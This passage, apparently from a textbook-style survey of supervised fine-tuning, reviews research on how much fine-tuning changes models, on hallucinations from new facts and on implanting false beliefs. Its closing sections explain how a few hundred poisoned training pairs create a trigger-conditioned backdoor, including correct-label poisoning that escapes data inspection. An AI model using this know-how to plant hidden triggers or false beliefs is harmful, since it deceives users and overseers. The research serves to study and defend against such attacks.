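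However, real models do not store one score per style, and the other parts of the formula are not fixed either. Fine-tuning can change what a model writes within a style, and it can teach forms that pretraining never supplied. Marks and colleagues give the example of the notation that Anthropic's models use to operate other software. No character in the pretraining text knows this notation, so the persona selection model must include the assistant's ability to learn new things. Bayes' rule alone cannot produce such a form, because a style that starts with zero weight stays at zero however many examples follow.

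The calculation also treats the examples as independent, but ten responses by one writer share that writer's habits. Together they are weaker evidence for "helpful answers in general" than ten responses by different people, and stronger evidence for the writer's habits. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that diverse prompts help.

Finally, the weight of a style depends on the prompt, and the formula does not determine how far a change on the training prompts carries over to other prompts. A dataset could raise the weight of German for every question or only for questions that contain a certain name, depending on the contrasts in the data and on how the model generalises.

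Some direct evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves a model's underlying abilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered these abilities and typically added a thin "wrapper" on top. Abilities that seemed to be lost came back after a few gradient steps on a related task.

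### Token by token

If fine-tuning mainly selects a style, a base model and its tuned version should agree on most tokens and disagree on those that set the tone. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,000 prompts in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer each prompt, always taking its most probable next token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and response so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the chat model chose.

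The chat model's token was also the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues called the remaining 7.8% of positions shifted. Common tokens there included "However", "Here", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember", along with the wording of refusals and warnings. Words that carried the facts of an answer mostly appeared where the two models agreed. In one example about dog breeds, the base model would also have produced the key word, "Chihuahua", after the chat model's opening. Llama 2's chat version had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning, but two models trained only with SFT showed similarly few shifts.

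The base and chat models disagreed most at the start of a response. From about the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token ranked on average among the base model's top five. The mixture account predicts this, because the opening words are evidence about the style. After "Thank you for asking!", a base model is unlikely to continue as if the text were a list of exam questions.

The early agreement also exposes a weakness in the method. The base model is given the chat model's response up to each token, so the comparison measures how well it can continue in a style rather than how often it would adopt that style on its own. If it were writing the response itself, it would diverge at the first different token and might never return. Much of the agreement is also uninformative, since any two competent models will agree on the end of a word or a common phrase. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the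 analysis on larger Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models and on OLMo, and found that the base and chat models disagreed more often when the base model was less certain of the next token.

Lin and colleagues obtained stronger evidence without changing the model's weights. They wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, that describes a helpful assistant and includes three sample questions with carefully styled answers. They gave a base model this prompt before each question and had OpenAI models grade the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table gives the averages.

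| Base model | Question in a simple template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Style made much of the difference. With plainly written sample answers and no description of the assistant, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. With the URIAL prompt, the same model's grade for factual accuracy rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although the prompt could hardly have supplied the facts needed for hundreds of unrelated questions. The prompt may have made existing knowledge easier to use, or the graders may have trusted well-presented answers more. The method was weak at mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues still considered fine-tuning necessary for both.

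### Instruction following from incomplete examples

An ordinary SFT pair could teach a model both what a good response looks like and how a response should depend on the instruction. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, separated the two by deleting every instruction from LIMA's data, including the 30 dialogues, and training on the responses alone, so that nothing in the dataset linked a question to its answer.

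They also trained models on pairs from a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title. A judge model then compared each of these models with the same base model trained normally on LIMA. In the table, 50% means equal quality.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses only | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
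| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone came close to normal training, so the base models must already have been able to match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this directly by measuring how often a model assigned a higher probability to a question's own answer than to the answer to an unrelated question. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. A base model fails as an assistant because it assigns still more probability to text that is not an answer at all, so raising the probability of answers in general is enough to make it produce the right one.

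The results were much the same for this version of OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in the pretraining text. Such data would have made these results less surprising.

The single-task results complicate the idea that examples simply make their own style more likely. When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only on poems answered in ordinary expository prose. The mathematics-trained model used the layout of its training data for questions that resembled school mathematics. Its other answers showed only small traces of that data, such as ending with four hash signs and a number.

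The mixture account can explain this if the competing hypotheses are broader than surface styles. A poem written in reply to a request for a poem is good evidence that the writer follows requests, but poor evidence that the writer always uses verse. The model trained on chess data answered almost everything with a chess game. On this account, the cause could be the prompts, which consisted of two players' ratings and did not ask for anything. Hewitt and colleagues instead suspect that the cause is the small number of opening moves with which most games begin.

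They also questioned what the token comparisons prove. A weak chess program's moves might match a strong one's 95% of the time, but finding the other 5% could still require great skill. To test whether the change from base model to assistant is simple as well as sparse, they wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the base model's token probabilities by the rules' output. One rule made the closing marker steadily more likely as the response grew. Another penalised tokens that had already appeared. The third changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. For instance, it made "I" and "should" less likely because base models used them to begin needless refusals.

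With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its LIMA-trained version, up from 2.4%. Removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. Many of the answers were coherent but poor, so the rules do not replace fine-tuning. But they improved this model about as much as the best single-task dataset did, even though they contain no information about how to answer any particular question.

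### How deep the changes go

A change of style can involve more than the last step of a model's computation. A language model passes each token through dozens of layers, and a final matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues tested how much this last step can do by training only an addition to the matrix, so that a Llama 2 base model would imitate the chat version's choices while all its earlier processing stayed the same.

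This removed all of the unsafe and toxic responses that the chat model's full training did. On average, it recovered 58% of that training's improvement in school mathematics and 78% of its improvement in truthfulness. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version.

The gap shows up in a question about the cost of some pastries. The base model added three prices without multiplying them by the quantities. With the new final matrix, it set out the steps as the chat model did and got each one right, but then gave the sum as $894 instead of $694. The step-by-step layout corrected most of the calculation and left one wrong digit. In a tally of changed tokens, that digit would count the same as a "However".

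*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what models represent internally with what they answer. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions could tell the two kinds of text apart well. The models' own answers did not distinguish them well, and tuning made those answers worse on average.

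For two of the models, Laubrock could compare versions saved after each stage of training, and found that the change had occurred during SFT. By joining the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another, Laubrock traced the change to the early layers. On a different task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true, tuning had the opposite effect and corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. These results fit the claim that fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge largely intact, but the changes were not limited to the last layers or to the form of the answer.

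A small amount of data could also determine the direction of the change. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it tended to give the opposite of the correct answer. It had learned from the labels to rely on a feature of its internal representation that was valid for news but misleading for chat.

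### Task complexity

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis cite evidence from small datasets, small sets of trained weights and short prompts, which are hard to compare. The hypothesis also relies on words such as "knowledge" and "format", so people can disagree about what would refute it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a single quantity, the length of a computer program.

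A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs, for example school mathematics problems and the percentage answered correctly. The complexity of the task at performance d, given a model, is

C(T at performance d | model) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d on T when it can use the model's weights

Without a model, a program that solves 90% of such problems would presumably be very long, because it would need code to interpret English as well as do arithmetic. The hypothesis is then that, for many such tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

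No general procedure can find the shortest program that reaches a given score, but any program that reaches it sets an upper limit on the complexity at that score. For example, if a 5,000-bit program scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways.

| Method | What the program contains | What it does when it runs |
|---|---|---|
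| Prompt | A few compressed examples, sometimes with a description of the task | Places them before each question |
| Data | A compressed sample of training pairs | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
| Adapter | The trained weights of a LoRA correction | Adds them to the model, then answers |

The length includes the Python script but not the standard software libraries it calls or the work of finding a good program. The researchers compress the text with the language model itself, so a passage takes more bits when the model assigns it a lower probability. That size is the next-token training loss, expressed in bits. In the earlier example, the response "Paris." and its closing marker had a loss of 6.91 nats, so storing them would take about 10 bits. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens took about 1 bit each, the dataset would fit into less than 100 kilobytes.

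The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics without adaptation. A 545-byte program, most of it the script, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. On instruction following, all three models tested reached their best scores with programs just over 1.25 megabytes long. Prompts tended to work best in the shortest programs, data in medium-length ones, and adapters in the longest.

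Pretraining made good performance possible, and later training made it reachable with almost no further information. The best program for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with random weights scored 1.1% on the mathematics problems. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 625 kilobytes. After all the later training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score.

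A simpler explanation for part of that second effect is that these models' later training included the training data for both the mathematics and the instruction-following benchmarks, so it had already done much of the adaptation that the programs would otherwise have had to do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two further tasks to separate the effects.

The definition helps settle part of the dispute over how many examples a model needs, because it measures a task's complexity at a given score. A task can be simple at one score and complex at a slightly higher one. For the largest Olmo 3 model, going from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits, and even the longest programs did not score substantially higher. A few examples can therefore be enough for most of the improvement, while further gains require much more information.

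But task complexity measures only how much information an adaptation needs, not what kind. A very short program can change the layout of a model's answers, its accuracy in arithmetic or how readily it refuses requests. A low figure therefore shows that the model needed little new information to perform the task, but the change may still have affected more than style.

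## Why the same dataset adds few facts and skills

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such reports in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and found that the models had learned to sound like ChatGPT without becoming more accurate.

### Imitating ChatGPT

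The team gathered ChatGPT answers that people had posted online: about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a published comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA for one epoch on up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

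The researchers measured style by comparing each answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
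| Includes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The scores on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions, moved differently. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
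| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the benchmark | 22 | 27 |

The fall in the second row may reflect the format of the answers rather than forgetting. The benchmark counts only exact matches, so a model that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose marks even when its answer includes the right name. But the broad mix also did not improve academic knowledge or coding. The 6,000 targeted pairs, which ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few sample questions, closed most of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap, probably mainly by teaching it to recall facts it already had and state them in the expected form.

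Crowd workers often missed the imitation model's errors. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. The workers' ratings soon stopped rising as more imitation data was added, but they kept rising with a larger base model.

### Answers the base model does not know

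A teacher model's answers contain facts that the student model has never learned. SFT then rewards the student for producing specific answers it cannot recall. The student may memorise these facts, or it may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, which would increase hallucinations (false statements presented as true).

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested what a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, knew. They used short questions about people, places and works, such as where a town is. They put each question to the model after ten different sets of sample questions and collected 17 answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if the model's most probable answer was right every time. By this test, 36% of the facts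 were unknown, 24% were highly known, and the rest were in between.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no harm, and deleting them barely changed the score. By epoch 50 the model had memorised every training answer, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A linear formula described the relationship well:

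accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Here K is the fraction of the whole dataset made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. In a dataset that is half known and half unknown, learning all the known examples adds 3.65 points and learning all the unknown ones subtracts 4.15. In the actual run with that mix, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at epoch 50.

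Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. That model's accuracy on test questions about highly known facts fell from 95.6% at its best point to 55.8% at epoch 50. The training also harmed performance on kinds of question absent from the training data, though less than half as much. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

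The most useful training facts were ones the base model got right only some of the time. Training on these gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, against 40.5% for highly known facts, mostly because the model became more reliable on other facts of this kind. Both datasets had the same format, so SFT must have improved recall as well as setting the format of the answers. This improvement is hard to describe as either style or new knowledge.

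Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In the half-and-half dataset, this raised accuracy to 61.8% on the questions the model answered, and further training no longer lowered it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions and declined some that it could have answered, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered.

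These results come from one model and one-line answers. Later work has tested newer models and longer answers, and has looked for the cause of the damage.

### Which new facts do the most damage

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what their model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They further pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on biographies of 2,000 of them and kept the other 1,000 unknown. For comparison, they fine-tuned one model entirely on known facts.

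When the researchers made one of the four kinds of fact entirely unknown, such as every field of study, the model's accuracy on known people's fields fell by more than half, and its accuracy on real-world questions also fell. When they replaced only some facts of that kind, accuracy fell slowly at first if known examples of the same kind stayed in the dataset. If they removed those examples, even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage. A dataset's overall share of new facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A company that adds a few hundred facts about its own products, without familiar facts of the same kind, could do more harm than it would expect from so few facts.

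The damage spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Training on a reasoning task with unknown facts lowered accuracy by 25.6% on the same task, by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Dang and colleagues also found that the affected models gave less weight to the person's name when answering, and so relied more on the surrounding words. Adding known examples at the end of training restored much of that attention to names. When known examples made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of the model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data worked less well.

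### Interference between new and old facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible causes. Training on unknown answers might teach the model to guess. New facts might use up storage that old facts need. Or learning a new fact might disturb old facts that the model represents similarly, which the researchers call interference.

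They first repeated the earlier result on another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on a separate set of well-known facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

Next they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers of letters and digits. The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real facts dropped by 39 points after it learned a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 after a million with random identifiers. If the cause were a habit of guessing or a shortage of storage, the two drops should have been similar.

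With 10,000 places of each kind, including two intermediate kinds, the damage correlated with how similar the base model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real city names.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
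| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network represents each subject as a vector k, called its key, and each possible answer as a vector u. A single matrix stores all the facts, and multiplying it by a subject's key gives a score for every answer. One training step on a new subject n with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject o by approximately

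change = η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_n · k_o]

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how far the two keys overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two keys are similar. If that score passes the score of "Italy", the model gives the wrong country. Many new facts push in different directions, but the typical size of their combined push still grows with the number of facts and their overlap with the old one. Facts that the model held with a wide margin are safer. The theory predicts the order of the four results in the table but not their size.

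This experiment covers facts that the base model knew firmly, so it does not rule out that the model habitually guesses on questions whose answers it never knew.

### Training without the errors

Interference suggests two remedies, depending on whether the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it still got 93.1% of the separate well-known facts right. Training only the feed-forward weights did as much damage as training everything. This is compatible with the changes in attention that Dang and colleagues saw, because changing the feed-forward layers also changes what later attention layers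 receive.

For developers who do want the new facts, the researchers used self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy. For the rest of the training they added a second term to the loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ × divergence from the saved copy's token probabilities

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, as did LoRA. A small change in the weights can still change the scores of particular answers, whereas the penalty on probabilities limits changes to those scores directly.

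Both remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Standard SFT slightly lowered accuracy on known facts, from the base model's 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training to 86.0%. Self-distillation also scored highest for the quality of its chat responses. Attention-only training scored lowest of the three methods, but still above the base model.

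Another approach is to remove unknown facts from the training responses. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this for responses to 3,468 prompts from OpenAssistant. A stronger model split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim stayed if the answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. The stronger model then rewrote the response without the other claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. This process kept about 79% of the factual claims.

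The table compares a model trained on the original responses with one trained on the rewritten responses. Each model wrote on 500 people and on 500 varied subjects, half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Test | Training responses | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied subjects | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| Varied subjects | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
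| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The rewriting cut unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but also halved the number of supported ones. Much of the reduction in unsupported claims came from the model declining to write about obscure people. The two models differed little on general tests such as coding and mathematics.

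A simpler method, training on the base model's own answers to factual prompts, did not help because those answers contained the base model's errors. Training on a much larger dataset, the Tülu 3 mix, was not a substitute either, and only 34.4% of the resulting model's biographical claims were supported.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known facts while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same. The model trained only on known facts declined 214 of the 500 biographies. The model trained with half the facts unknown declined 13, and the one trained with all of them unknown declined 4. A likely reason is that refusals in the training data teach a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer only if the other responses use facts it does know. This evidence for a habit of guessing is stronger than the interference experiments' evidence against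 it, though both effects may occur in an ordinary dataset.

### Skills grow with the number of examples

A fact is either in the training data or absent from it, but a skill such as solving equations applies to problems the model has never seen. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets of increasing size, up to 10,000 examples, for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Performance P rose with the number of examples D approximately as

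P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.78. A model that scored 20% after 100 examples would then score about 36% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. The curve has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, but it had not done so in the range that the researchers tested.

They also compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses to those problems in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version's in 0.24%. Like the crowd workers in the ChatGPT study, GPT-4o rewarded style. Studies that rely on such preferences will therefore tend to find that a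 small dataset is enough.

The results contradict one reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that about a thousand examples bring a model close to its best on every task. They are less clear evidence on whether the ability comes from pretraining, because test scores do not distinguish between a model that has learned something new and one that more reliably applies a method it already had. Better base models also stayed ahead at every dataset size, as the hypothesis would predict.

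### A thousand reasoning examples

In early 2025 two projects seemed to show that a model can be fine-tuned to solve hard mathematics problems with very little data. *LIMO* (2025) reported 57.1% on AIME, a difficult competition for school students, and 94.8% on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, after training on 817 examples. These were strong scores at the time, and earlier fine-tuned models had used about a hundred times as much data. *s1* (2025) cut a pool of 59,000 problems to 1,000, each with a long worked solution from one of Google's reasoning models. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), training on these 1,000 problems took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

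Neither dataset is likely to have taught the model much mathematics. A few hundred solutions cannot cover the methods that such competitions require, and *LIMO* proposes that the examples draw out knowledge from pretraining. *s1* also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through its developer's full post-training, so its thousand examples are weak evidence of how much data a base model would need.

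The examples could more plausibly teach the model to work at length, check its steps and try another method when one fails. These habits are part of the form of a response, but they also raise accuracy, because a model that writes out more intermediate steps can solve problems it would get wrong in a short answer. The line between style and skill is hard to draw here. All the examples share this general way of working, so a small dataset can teach it, just as it can teach a tone.

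*s1* also claimed that its model became more accurate as it spent longer on a problem. The researchers varied the length by cutting the reasoning short or, when the model tried to stop, adding the word "Wait" so that it continued. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models without the fine-tuning, and traced it mainly to the cuts. Stopping a model early makes it less accurate, so accuracy rises with length whether or not the training examples taught the model anything.

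A direct test would be to train a much weaker base model on the same examples. It should gain about as much if the examples teach the skill. If they only bring out a skill the stronger model already had, the weaker model should copy the long solutions but still get the answers wrong. The ChatGPT imitation study ran a similar test with LLaMA, which gained the style but not the accuracy, though the training data did not consist of long worked solutions. The power law also suggests that small reasoning datasets achieve only part of the possible gain. Developers accordingly use much larger ones, such as the Olmo 3 reasoning mix, which has more than two million examples.

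### Which tasks change only at the surface

Chen and colleagues trained only an addition to a model's final matrix, which offers a way to sort tasks by how deep a change they need. Their results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model differed greatly between tasks. Lower scores are better for harm and toxicity, and the lowest possible harm score is 1.00.

| Test | Base model | With the new final matrix | Chat version |
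|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| School mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

A refusal depends largely on the first few words, which may be why the final matrix is enough to produce one. In the first ten or so tokens of a response, the modified model's probabilities nearly matched those of the chat version. A gap remained later in the response, where the answer depends more on combining earlier information.

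The researchers also extracted this surface change from a smaller model and used it to improve a larger one's behaviour. When further fine-tuning had stripped a model of its safe behaviour, adding the change back restored 88% of the effect without lowering the model's score for academic knowledge. A behaviour that a developer can detach and reattach is probably also easy for an attacker to remove.

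### Implanting a false belief

SFT can add facts if the dataset repeats them enough. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining ended, then tested it on questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song. The model's score rose from 12 to 37 out of 100. A version first trained on multi-step questions rose from 27 to 55, but scored 71 when the researchers put the relevant event in the prompt instead of training on it.

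A much more thorough method can even override what a model already knows. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of AI-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat a false claim as true. For each of 24 claims, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

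That is more text for a single claim than the 15 million tokens in a 50,000-pair SFT dataset. The models began to accept the claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims took more. Repeating fewer documents worked almost as well for plausible claims, but worse for absurd ones. A large part of every batch supports the same claim, so the claim gains the advantage that a consistent style has in an ordinary SFT dataset.

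Paraphrases of a single description were enough to make a model give the false answer when asked directly, but the model needed many different kinds of document to use the claim in related reasoning. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. Documents that stated the claim clearly and did not contradict one another helped.

Slocum and colleagues used several tests to measure how deeply a model believed a claim. "Belief" here means that the model acts and reasons as if the claim were true.

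- They gave it tasks that depended on the claim indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models mostly used the false temperature.
- They warned it that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against it for four turns. Most beliefs survived, except some of the most absurd. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.
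- They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true from false statements by the model's internal states. Standard probes took most of the implanted claims for true. Stricter probes, which the researchers built specifically to detect such claims, still missed the most plausible ones but caught most of the others.

Claims that contradict basic science held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Even when the stricter probes flagged a claim, the model did not necessarily disbelieve it, since the probes may have detected the unusual wording of the synthetic documents.

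Training on invented conversations implanted beliefs as well as training on documents did, provided the loss counted the user's words along with the assistant's. The beliefs were weaker when the loss left out the prompt tokens, as is usual in SFT. A large enough set of ordinary-looking instruction-response pairs could therefore also implant a false belief, though probably a weaker one.

Training on so many documents about one claim requires a separate run for each set of claims and can have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that it made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model worse at telling real people and places from invented ones. They instead trained a single model on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, placing each fact in a marked section of the prompt before its documents. They then put a new false fact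 in that section and asked about it. The original model treated such a fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

However, this model gave up the claims more readily under pressure from the user than models trained on each fact separately did. It had learned a rule about how to treat one part of the prompt, and the rule worked for facts that were not in its training data.

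## How a small number of poisoned examples creates a triggered behaviour

A backdoor is also a rule about one part of the prompt. In the earlier example, 250 of 50,000 training pairs teach a model to answer in German when a certain name appears. The clean pairs outnumber the poisoned ones 199 to 1, but they mostly don't cancel their effect, because hardly any of them train the model on what to do when the name appears.

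### What each example changes

A model with only two adjustable numbers shows why. Let the log-odds that it answers a prompt in German be

log-odds of German = b + w × t

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the name and 0 if it does not. The number b sets how readily the model answers in German in general, and w sets how much the name adds. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used a linear classifier of this kind, with one weight for each word or phrase, to work out how poisoned examples affect training.

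Under the standard loss for a two-way choice, each training example pushes the two numbers by

push on b = g − p

push on w = t × (g − p)

where g is 1 if the training answer is in German and 0 if it is in English, and p is the model's current probability of German. Suppose that w starts at 0 and that the model has a 0.5% chance of answering any prompt in German. At that starting point, the pushes from the whole dataset add up as follows.

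| Training pairs | Number | Total push on b | Total push on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | +248.75 | +248.75 |
| Clean | 49,750 | −248.75 | 0 |
| All | 50,000 | 0 | +248.75 |

The pushes on b cancel, but the clean pairs don't push on w because t is 0 for all of them, so the poisoned pairs increase w unopposed. As w grows, the model gives German a higher probability after the name, so the poisoned pairs push less on both b and w, and the clean pairs drive b down. The finished model answers in German when the name appears and almost never otherwise.

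Adding another 50,000 clean pairs without the name would halve the poison share but leave the push on w unchanged, so in this simple model the number of poisoned pairs determines how strongly the language model learns the association. But a behaviour without a trigger depends on b alone, and every clean pair counteracts it. To make the language model answer half of all prompts in German, an attacker would need German answers in about half of the dataset.

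The poisoned examples also reinforce one another, as examples written in a consistent style do, because all 250 pair the name with German, whatever else they contain.

A real language model represents a name with many internal features rather than a single weight. Other names and topics activate some of the same features, so clean examples do disturb the association a little. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts interfere with old ones in proportion to how similarly the model represents them. If the same holds here, a distinctive trigger should be easier to attach a behaviour to than one that resembles ordinary prompts. Clean examples that contain the trigger or something close to it change w directly, and some kinds of clean data strengthen a backdoor.

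### The experiments of 2023

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each. Half of the datasets were for classifying texts as favourable or unfavourable, and half as toxic or non-toxic. The poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned a film character and carried a positive label. The researchers then tested the models on negative texts about the character from 13 datasets not used in training. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, labelled 92.8% of these texts positive but was no less accurate on ordinary texts.

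Poisoned examples with correct labels, meaning favourable texts about the character, also worked, but less well. A hundred of them produced wrong answers on 55.6% of the test texts, and 400 on 77.6%. The two-number model predicts this difference because the push is proportional to g − p, which is large when the label contradicts the prediction and small when it matches. Correct labels still have an advantage for an attacker, since a person checking the data would find nothing wrong.

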